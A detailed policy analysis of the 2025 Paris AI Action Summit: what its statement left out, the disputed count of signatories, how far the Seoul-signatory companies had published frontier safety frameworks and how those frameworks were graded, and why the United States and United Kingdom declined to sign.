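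The paragraph on trust and safety contains the clause on voluntary commitments and two plans, to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. At Bletchley, many of the same governments had warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. The Paris statement contains nothing about loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, or frontier models as a category.

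Thresholds are missing too, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready for this summit. When Transformer published the leaked draft, it pointed out that the draft also had no plan for developing them later. The final text has no new deadline and no explanation of what became of the work.

The signatories also did not mention the companies' safety frameworks. They could have done so in one sentence without judging them, for instance by recording how many companies had published one. A loose reading of the promise to continue work on transparency might include publishing frameworks, but the text does not connect the two.

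The December draft included the network of AI safety institutes, but the final statement does not mention it or name a substitute. If governments had given the network even a small role in monitoring the companies' frameworks, a later review would have had a starting point. The statement's references to cooperation on governance are mainly to the UN, and Hersey had already noticed in early February that the drafters were giving UN bodies more prominence and the OECD less.

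The signatories also made no mention of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and his colleagues had published just before the summit. People in Paris knew about the report. According to Hersey, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, told Bengio at an event there on 9 February that it was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 pages of the 400-page Chinese translation. The statement does mention a scientific panel, but that is a separate UN project.

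In the last paragraph, the signatories say they will "follow up on our commitments" at a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. "Our commitments" most naturally means the signatories' own plans in the statement, since they only note the companies' promises. None of the four events has a stated task concerning frontier safety. The list also omits the next summit in the series, which India later hosted.

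### How many signed

Press reports differed on the number of signatories. The Brussels Times gave 58 countries in its headline, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), while AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed a figure of 61 nations to the Élysée. CSIS also gave 61, but counted "countries and regional blocs" together.

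The best count is 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission, or 60 in all. The official copy from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists all 60 without duplicates. Press reports also give 58 countries. Neither the Canadian list nor the Élysée's contains 61 states.

The list in the Élysée release is longer, with 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are states, but Estonia appears twice, so only 57 different states are named. Cambodia is missing; it may have joined later, or French officials may have left it out by mistake. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported the Élysée as saying on the day that more countries might still sign, which would explain some of the confusion.

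The remaining 15 entries are organisations. Besides the European and African Union bodies, they include the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, research institutions, a consumer group and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. None of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments is on the list.

All 27 EU member states signed, making up almost half of the states on the Canadian list. China also signed, though it had not signed the ministers' statement on thresholds in Seoul. Of the six countries where the twenty companies are based, only the United States did not sign. Eleven of the companies are based there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so even the weak acknowledgement in the final text lacked the support of the government with the most direct authority over most of the companies.

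## What happened to the companies' safety frameworks at the summit

When the summit opened on 10 February 2025, about half of the twenty signatory companies had published a safety framework, probably eleven if xAI's draft counts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among them, so officials in Paris had plenty to review. They could also have named the companies that had not published a framework by the deadline.

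### How many companies had published

Four of the frameworks had been public for months by the summit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates Anthropic's to September 2023, OpenAI's to December 2023, Google DeepMind's to May 2024 and Magic's to July 2024. Magic had therefore written its framework about seven months before it signed the commitments. Anthropic later revised its policy, and version 2.0, from October 2024, was in force during the summit, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

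Several other frameworks came out close to the deadline. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is dated February 2025, and the company writes that the framework grew out of the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison from March, links to a Cohere file with February in its name and an Amazon file whose name ends in "final-2-9". The Amazon file name suggests that the company probably finished its framework on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. Meta's first framework and a second version of Google DeepMind's also came out shortly before the summit.

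The closest record of which companies had published safety frameworks when the summit opened is an early version of METR's list. It probably dates from February or early March, because it includes Amazon's framework but not Nvidia's, which METR had added by March. It lists eleven companies as having published: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It lists seven as not having published: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group.

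A count of eleven frameworks may be slightly too high for the morning of 10 February. xAI had only a draft, and METR's March comparison links to a version dated 20 February, nine days after the summit ended. An earlier draft may have been online by the 10th, but at most ten frameworks were finished.

Other counts differ, mainly because they measure different things. The Midas Project (2025), an American technology watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and reported in a press release of 19 February that ten had not fully met their commitments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) breaks the same results down into six companies that met the commitments, four that partly did and six that did not. Nine months after the summit, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories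 had not published a framework.

| Count | Date | Companies covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early list | February or early March 2025 | All twenty | Eleven had published, seven had not, two listed separately |
| The Midas Project | 19 February 2025 | The original sixteen | Six met every part of the commitments, ten did not |
| METR, comparison | March 2025 | All twenty | Twelve had published |
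| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | November 2025 | All twenty | Eight had not published |

Nvidia's publication accounts for the difference between eleven and twelve, and IBM and Samsung account for most of the remaining difference. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR therefore lists only six companies as having published nothing after Nvidia published, whereas the count of eight evidently includes IBM and Samsung.

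Midas set a harder test, under which a company could publish a framework and still fail. It listed Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fulfilled every part of the commitments, along with Mistral, which had published nothing. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Fs probably went to companies without a suitable document, since four of the original sixteen had no framework and adding IBM and Samsung makes six.

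The companies with no safety framework to show included all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the only French one. MiniMax and 01.ai had signed only on the Friday before the summit, but Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had had almost nine months.

### What took place in Paris

The official programme apparently had no session on the frameworks. In a commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described hastily arranged presentations in hotels, but he is the only source for them. He counted himself among the AI safety specialists who had come to Paris expecting the hosts to respect the process begun at Bletchley. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet mention side events in another RUSI commentary but don't say where they were held.

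They thought political momentum had faded at the main summit, but wrote that the side events demonstrated a year of progress in research on managing AI risks. Neither commentary names the companies that presented or the officials who attended. A company could have given an excellent account of its framework at a side event without any government having to respond, and companies without a framework had no reason to take part.

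The summit also gave the International AI Safety Report little attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it was discussed in a back room, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes a side event in a back room while executives took centre stage. Both writers were sharply critical of the summit, and the signatories' failure to mention the report in the Paris statement matters more than the choice of room. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made the more substantial complaint in Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that the summit should at least have addressed the security concerns the report raised.

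Comparing the report with the frameworks would have been useful, because the companies disagreed about which risks were severe. According to METR, Google DeepMind's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. G42 planned to monitor biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere, which sells to businesses, concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

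Some of this variation is sensible, since a company that sells office software may not need the same tests as one trying to build the world's most capable model. But each company had decided for itself what to leave out. Someone could have used the report as a checklist and asked Meta, for instance, why its framework did not cover loss of control.

### What a stocktake would have needed

A reviewer would first have needed a list of the companies and what each had promised. The UK government had already published the names, and the promises were public too, so the organisers would have had to decide only how to treat the four companies added late.

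The second requirement was a common template, because nobody in Seoul had told the companies what form their frameworks should take. Anthropic uses "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI and Microsoft grade risks from low to critical. A reviewer would have had to translate these into the commitments' terms before comparing the frameworks.

Others had already done much of that work. The UK AI Safety Institute, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each analysed the practices that frameworks had in common, without scoring the frameworks (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). METR's first version, from August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, available five months before the summit, provided a way to score them on seven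 criteria, each graded from A to F.

Companies were also willing to fill in a common form. Two months after Paris, Microsoft submitted its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) under a voluntary scheme run with the OECD. The company had to answer set questions, beginning with how it defines and classifies AI risks. The French could have sent the Seoul signatories a similar form in the autumn of 2024, although the Hiroshima scheme does not itself review the Seoul commitments.

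A stocktake also needed a reviewer, and the organisers had nobody in place. A reviewer could have checked whether OpenAI had made the promises it agreed to in Seoul just by reading, but would have needed access to its staff and records to check whether it tests its models as promised. Stelling and her colleagues later covered all twelve frameworks in a little over 100 pages of documents, with four researchers scoring and checking. An AI safety institute could have managed a simpler version in the weeks before the summit, though not for frameworks that appeared on the last weekend.

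The last requirement was a published result, which could have been very simple. In 2010 two researchers at the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group examined ten pledges that G20 leaders had made in June and were due to fulfil by their Seoul summit in November. *G20 Accountability* (Guebert and Demneri, 2010) lists the pledges in a table, with a yes or no for whether the G20 had complied and a column for comments. The researchers published it on 12 November, the summit's final day.

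Guebert and Demneri were outsiders, as Midas was in 2025, and METR states that listing a framework is not an endorsement of its contents. The organisers could have given one of these exercises official standing by inviting its authors to report to the ministers or by asking the companies to reply, which would have required one political decision and very little new research.

### A one-page review of two companies

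Ministers could have read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was published in December 2023. Mistral had not published a framework. The table applies the commitments to these two companies, but covers only publication, thresholds and the undertaking not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below those thresholds.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by the summit | Met | Not met |
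| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Met in form: four grades of risk in each of four areas, with some wording open to dispute | No public evidence |
| Do not deploy above the threshold | Met on paper: no deployment above "medium" after safeguards | No public evidence |
| Do not develop above the threshold | Unclear: development may continue at "high" | No public evidence |
| Question for the company | Is "high" or "critical" the level of intolerable risk? | When will you publish? |

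OpenAI's four areas were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In each area, the company graded a model low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying safeguards. Suppose a new model was graded "high" for biological weapons before safeguards. If the safeguards lowered the grade to "medium", OpenAI could release the model. If the grade stayed "high", OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it. OpenAI had to stop development only if a model was still "critical" after safeguards.

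OpenAI's rule satisfies the Seoul commitments if "critical" is the grade that counts as intolerable risk. If "high" is already intolerable, the rule let OpenAI go on developing a model with an intolerable risk. That matters even before a model is released, because people inside the company can misuse it and others can steal it. OpenAI wrote its framework five months before the Seoul summit, so it did not have to settle which grade counted as intolerable.

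A reviewer could also have checked the rule against known cases. OpenAI had rated two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, "medium" because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Under the framework, OpenAI could release them, but it would have had to hold them back if they had been rated "high", one grade up. How reassuring that is depends on where OpenAI drew the line between the two grades, and Midas judged the thresholds of every company it graded, including OpenAI and Microsoft, vague and incomplete.

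Comparing Microsoft's framework with OpenAI's would have raised the same question. Both companies use the same four risk grades and require a model to be at "low" or "medium" after safeguards before release. But if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it promises to pause both development and deployment until its safeguards are adequate. So if a model remained at "high" after safeguards, Microsoft would apparently have to stop developing it, while OpenAI could continue.

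Microsoft's framework also has gaps. The company first tests models for general abilities such as mathematical reasoning and software engineering, and examines dangerous capabilities more closely only if a model shows a significant jump. Executives or their delegates make the final decision on release, based partly on whether the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft reasonably defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young, but flexible wording also makes it harder for an outsider to say that a model has crossed one.

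A review would have recorded that Mistral, the host country's only signatory, had broken its promise to publish a safety framework. The missing framework is not evidence that Mistral's models were dangerous or that its staff did no safety testing. The hosts might not have welcomed a finding against Mistral, since Transformer complained that participants in Paris had to sit through endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups. But there is no evidence that the hosts avoided a review for Mistral's sake.

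METR's March comparison covers all twelve frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon lacked only conditions for halting development, and Magic lacked only conditions for halting deployment. xAI had thresholds but no conditions for halting either. Naver had conditions for halting deployment but no thresholds or conditions for halting development. Cohere and Nvidia had none of the three.

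Ministers could have cited METR's finding that six of the twenty companies had frameworks with a condition for halting development. That count is generous, because METR recorded only whether a framework contained such a condition, and OpenAI is included even though its condition applies only at the "critical" level. Midas also judged that six companies had met every part of the commitments, but its six exclude Meta, which METR's include.

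The companies also had an interest in having their frameworks compared. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Without a shared review, each developer had to judge for itself what its competitors had promised, and could cite their weaker policies to justify relaxing its own.

An official record of what each company was promising in February 2025 would also have helped later reviewers. In July 2026, these reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

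### What SaferAI found when it graded the frameworks

SaferAI, the research organisation where Stelling and her colleagues worked, later produced the fullest examination. It graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether a company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each risk area, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

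The researchers scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject in part but leaves important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly do better. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. A company's overall result is the average of its scores, weighted towards the criteria the researchers thought mattered most.

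The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. No company reached 50% in any of the four areas.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, on each of the 65 criteria, it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted. It would score 54%, three times the median score.

The 54% figure is the most useful result for judging what the summit missed, because at least one company had already accepted each provision counted in it. A session in which companies explained their best provisions to each other might have encouraged some copying. But a small developer might not be able to afford all of them at once, and provisions written for different businesses might not fit together. And because the figure describes what companies wrote, even a framework that scored 54% might make little difference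 in practice.

Companies would have gained most from copying each other on governance, where the median score was 20% and combining the companies' best practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk. Both arrangements are familiar in banks and airlines, and a company can adopt them without solving any scientific problem.

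Adopting the combined best practices would have helped least with analysing and evaluating risk, where even they scored only 39%. This area includes thresholds, which were central to what the companies had agreed to in Seoul, and ministers could have raised its weaknesses in Paris. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most also kept their discretion over whether to pause development and did not make clear who had the final say.

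These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company could do everything in the commitments' eight paragraphs and still score badly, because the paragraphs do not require it to have an internal auditor or specify a number of deaths. The study also covers only documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score too low, and one that ignores its good promises would score too high. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process but did not assess the quality of that process.

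Some of the documents were also newer than the summit. The study assesses Anthropic's version from May 2025, and credits Google DeepMind with covering harmful manipulation, a risk METR had not found in the company's framework in March. The scores therefore only approximate what reviewers would have seen in February. They may be too high for companies that had since improved their frameworks, or too low for any that had weakened them.

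The authors were not neutral either. One of them, Campos, had written in his RUSI commentary that the summit was a setback for managing AI risk, and he was the lead author of the proposal from which the criteria came. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which finished third. The authors disclose this help and publish their reasons and supporting quotations for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

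Such choices affect the ranking most. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The complaint about thresholds is better supported, since Midas had reached much the same conclusion with its own grades eight days after the summit closed.

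## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

On 11 February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement. Nine of the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI graded are American, and the British government had started the summit series and helped to recruit the companies. The two governments had different reasons for refusing, although the press often reported the refusals as one story. The British government complained that the text said too little about governance and national security. The US government gave no official reason at first, so most accounts rely on Vice President JD Vance's speech that day and on press reports about what his government disliked in the wording.

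### Vance's speech

Vance told the other leaders that his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which he recalled as the theme of an earlier summit. He thought that people at conferences on new technology were often too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite attitude. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes four main points:

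- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the US should be the partner other countries choose.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive, not replace them.

US Vice President JD Vance spent the longest part of his speech on regulation. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, because he thought it led to the policing of "so-called misinformation". He complained that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, left small firms with endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, so some blocked European users. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

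Neither law was written to control severe risks from frontier models. Vance did not name the EU's AI Act, which does impose duties on developers of such models, and he did not mention the Paris statement or the Seoul commitments. The speech is good evidence of what the administration thought about binding rules, especially foreign ones, but much weaker evidence of its view of American companies' voluntary promises.

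Vance's argument about established companies comes closest to the subject of the commitments. He said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often the companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

France's AI commission had made much the same argument a year earlier, so on this point Vance was closer to his hosts than the tone of his speech suggests. Both versions of the argument are limited by the fact that the Seoul commitments do not bind start-ups that never signed them, and so cannot price those firms out of the market. The commitments could do so if a government later turned them into law without adjusting them for smaller firms.

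Vance complained about bias in what models produce. He recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, and promised that AI systems developed in the US would be free of ideological bias. To keep that promise, the government would have to make some demands of developers. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, an expert comment from the University of Oxford, similarly finds that, alongside its appeal to American interests, the speech raised four ethical considerations that arguably favour certain kinds of regulation, whether or not Vance intended this. It describes the first as an argument about fairness that was really about antitrust, the law against abuses of market power.

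He was also willing to restrict AI to keep it away from hostile states. He said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries, spy on people and spread propaganda. His administration, he said, would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. He told other governments that they would never benefit from partnering with such regimes, and that cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, for example, would let a foreign power into their networks.

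He named no country in this passage, but it plainly fits China, which signed the Paris statement. China's signature probably does not explain the American refusal by itself, since the US had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China in 2023. But that was under President Biden, and the new administration may have been less willing to sign a statement alongside China.

The most quoted line of Vance's speech, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", came in a passage on energy. He said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories. He was more careful at the end, when he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable in the right ones. He added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

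Vance's comparison with a sword shows that he had misuse in mind, where the danger depends on who has the technology. Several of the companies' frameworks also concentrate on keeping models away from people who would build weapons with them. The comparison doesn't fit loss of control, in which a model causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Vance left room for safety work in that closing remark but proposed none.

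Macron answered Vance in the closing session. According to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*, he defended Europe's approach, called for international governance and said, "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress." The day before, he had told investors that Europe had to simplify its regulations. The two leaders disagreed about how much regulation AI needed, and neither addressed in these speeches whether companies had kept their promises.

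### What Washington objected to

Reuters reported that the US did not immediately explain why it had not signed. Early that afternoon, LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) had already relayed reports that the US had raised concerns about the text, which was said to refer to "sustainable and inclusive AI". The Times reported that the US wanted no mention of existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

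These reports can be compared with the text that governments signed, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full.

| Reported American objection | What the final statement contains |
|---|---|
| "Sustainable and inclusive AI" | Both adjectives in the title, and sustainability among the six priorities |
| Environmental impact | A passage on AI and energy that welcomes an observatory with the International Energy Agency |
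| The United Nations | References to General Assembly resolutions, the Sustainable Development Goals, UNESCO and the Global Digital Compact |
| Existential risk | Nothing |

The drafters could not have satisfied the first objection without renaming the document. On 5 February, in the last week before the summit, EU governments were voting on a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence". Two days later the Council circulated it with "for People and the Planet" added to the title. If the Americans had objected by then, the French did not accommodate them.

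Vance's speech makes this report more believable. His attack on "ahistorical social agendas" in AI suggests why his government might dislike the word "inclusive", particularly in a statement that also mentions gender equality. He also complained that friendly countries were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids, which fits an objection to "sustainable". But he did not connect either complaint to the statement, so the link is an inference.

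The objection to the UN has less support, because Vance did not mention it in Paris. It would still have been a substantial reason not to sign. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel under the UN's Global Digital Compact. This was one of the few firm commitments in the text, and a government that wanted to keep the UN out of AI governance would have had to accept it.

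Existential risk cannot explain the refusal, because the statement did not mention it. The full draft of 30 January, which Transformer leaked, did not mention it either. If Washington did ask for its removal, it asked either after the French had already left it out or within the ten days between Donald Trump taking office on 20 January and that draft. The French also had their own reasons to avoid the subject, so its absence is poor evidence of American pressure.

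None of these reported objections concerns the clause on voluntary commitments. The administration may have had no view of it, or may have thought it harmless, since a government gives up nothing by noting its companies' promises. These objections are not enough evidence to cite the American refusal as a rejection of the Seoul commitments.

The United States' wider dispute with Europe may also have contributed to its decision not to sign. On 10 February, the summit's first day, Trump announced 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium imports, and the EU warned of countermeasures. Vance's remarks about European regulators were part of the same dispute. The administration was three weeks old and at odds with the hosts over trade, so it had little to gain from signing their statement. This could explain the refusal even if the United States had no objection to the wording, but the evidence is circumstantial,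 and it would not explain the specific complaints in the press.

### Whether the American safety institute attended

Staff of the US AI Safety Institute were probably absent from the official delegation. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited two people familiar with Washington's plans and a third briefed on them, who said the delegation would include no technical staff from the institute. The administration had scrapped plans to send officials from Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, which housed the institute, and had cancelled the trips of the institute's representatives.

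The White House confirmed that Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of its Office of Science and Technology Policy would accompany Vance. The institute and the two departments did not immediately comment. Reuters published its report before the summit opened, so it is evidence only of what the administration planned, and it does not rule out staff attending a side event on their own account.

The summit had no session on the frameworks, so the cancellations mattered less than they would have otherwise. Still, the institute's staff were the American officials best placed to discuss what OpenAI's risk grades meant or whether Meta's framework covered enough. Their department reportedly had nobody in the delegation, nine months after its then secretary launched the international network of safety institutes.

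### The British explanation

The British government took most of a day to explain why it had not signed. Early on the afternoon of 11 February, Keir Starmer's spokesman refused to discuss "live" talks in Paris and said only that the UK would sign initiatives that were in its national interest. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that a spokesperson later said the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security and the challenge that AI poses to it.

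Ministers kept to this explanation for months. Lord Vallance repeated the point about practical clarity in a written answer of 26 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records that in July, during House of Lords questions about AI and the news media, the Earl of Effingham asked why the government had refused to sign. Twycross (2025), a minister at the culture department, replied by letter on 24 July in nearly the same words Downing Street had used. The consistency shows that the government had settled on a line, but neither answer added any detail to it.

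Feryal Clark, a technology minister, gave slightly more detail on 7 March in an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. She said the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on all parts of the declaration. So the government had tried to change the statement before declining to sign it. Clark did not identify the disputed parts in that passage.

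The drafts are consistent with her account. The body of the final statement is almost identical to the 30 January version, so whatever the British proposed after that date changed almost nothing in it. The one visible late change, removing the line about mapping AI governance, made the text less practical.

The UK did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Its signing of the sustainability agreement suggests that it did not object to the French agenda as a whole, or to environmental language as such. Cybersecurity was also one of the areas in which the UK wanted the main text to go further.

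### How well the British reason fits the text

The complaint about governance is easy to support. In the relevant paragraph, the signatories recognise the need for dialogue, underline the need for "a global reflection", take note of discussions in other forums and reaffirm an existing UN process. They do not decide which institution should do what, or by when. Even the co-chairs of the summit's governance group described part of their discussions as inconclusive.

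The version of the statement that the Élysée released has a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. If the British complaint about national security meant that they wanted a passage on military AI, they were asking for something that earlier summits had always left out, including when Britain hosted.

But a civil AI model can also threaten national security, since a member of the public could use an ordinary chatbot to get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The Paris statement leaves out such cases, although ministers at Seoul, including the UK's, had discussed them. On this reading, the British objection was sound, and the footnote does not resolve it.

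Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and data, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what exactly in the statement the British government disagreed with. Few of the statement's sentences were controversial, but the government objected mainly to what the text left out.

A better reason to doubt that the stated complaint was the whole explanation is that the UK had accepted vague texts before, including the ministers' statement on thresholds that it helped broker in Seoul. The Paris statement was non-binding, and the British said they agreed with much of it. They could have signed and published their reservations, much as Italy had done in the EU's vote. The text's lack of substance explains why they were dissatisfied, but not why they thought refusing was worth the diplomatic damage.

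In May 2024 the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured commitments from the first sixteen companies. MLex reported that it was still adding companies on 7 February 2025, four days before it refused to sign the Paris statement. This involvement makes the UK's explanation more credible, because it had good grounds to reject a statement that merely noted the commitments. It also makes the explanation stranger, because the public reason was about governance and national security in general. The UK could easily have made the far more specific objection that Paris should have reviewed the companies' frameworks or taken up the work on thresholds.

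The phrase "harder questions around national security" may have been a diplomatic way of saying this. Three days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so the emphasis on security was not an excuse made up for the summit. But there is no direct evidence that the government refused to sign in order to defend the Seoul commitments, and it did not claim that it had.

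### Whether Britain followed Washington

The alternative explanation, that the UK did not want to be seen siding with Europe against Trump, gained support because many people had formed a view before Downing Street gave a reason for not signing. LBC had already reported on 11 February that the UK was said to have followed the US in not signing.

The British government denied that it had followed Washington. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reported that a spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US", and described the aim as a balance between opportunity and security. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025) reported that Alex Norris, a minister, said the next morning that the government made decisions based on what was best for the British people. These denials are weak evidence, since a government that had followed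 Washington would have issued them too.

The agreements that the UK did sign are better evidence that it was not simply copying the United States. Sustainability was reportedly one of the things the Americans disliked most, yet the UK signed a separate agreement on it at the same summit. Clark's account of long negotiations with the French also suggests that the UK had a dispute of its own, since it would have had little reason to work on the wording if it were only following the Americans.

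The two explanations are compatible. British officials may have been unhappy with the text for their own reasons but prepared to sign it until the US refused. After that, signing would have placed the UK with the EU and China against the US, and not signing would have drawn less attention. This would explain why they refused a text they mostly agreed with, but it is conjecture about motive. The reports show that the refusals came on the same day, but not that Washington asked for British support or that London offered it.

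The two governments had different views on safety. Vance thought that governments worried too much about it and wanted them to concentrate on growth, while the British objected that the statement did too little about security. A revised text that satisfied London, with clearer international governance and more on severe misuse, would probably have moved further from what Washington wanted. Some shorthand accounts of the summit wrongly imply that both governments opposed safety measures.

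The American and British positions were closest on national security. Vance promised to keep chips and advanced models from adversaries, and the British wanted the statement to address AI's challenge to national security. But the Americans did not object, in Vance's speech or in their reported complaints, that the statement said too little about the subject.

### What the refusals meant for the Seoul commitments

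Only companies had made the Seoul commitments, so the American and British governments did not withdraw from them by refusing to sign in Paris. Nothing in the text of the commitments makes a company's duties depend on its government's support, so OpenAI's voluntary promise to follow its framework applied on 12 February just as it had on the 10th. Both governments had also joined the Seoul Declaration and the ministers' statement on thresholds in 2024, and declining to sign a different document in Paris did not cancel either. The British government kept its list of signatory companies online.

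The refusals showed how little official support the commitments had in the countries where that support mattered most. The table compares the home countries of the twenty companies on the UK government's list with the list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

| Home country | Signatory companies | Number | Signed the Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 11 | No |
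| China | 01.ai, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai | 3 | Yes |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | 2 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 2 | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | 1 | Yes |
| France | Mistral AI | 1 | Yes |

Eleven of the twenty companies are American, as are nine of the twelve that had published the promised frameworks by METR's count in March 2025. The other nine companies are based in countries that signed the Paris statement, but only Naver, G42 and Cohere had published a framework. The governments that noted the voluntary commitments therefore had authority over few of the companies that had acted on them. The United States, which had authority over most of those companies, did not sign.

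None of the twenty companies has its headquarters in the UK, although Google DeepMind, which wrote Google's framework, is based in London. The British refusal mattered instead because the UK had founded the summit series, set up the first AI safety institute and worked with South Korea to secure the companies' commitments. The statement's signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits in the same sentence that notes those commitments, so the UK turned down a text that praised its own work. South Korea did sign.

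Of the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Paris statement, and only the US and the UK did not. Their absence made little substantive difference to the clause, since it called for no action and their signatures would not have turned it into a stocktake.

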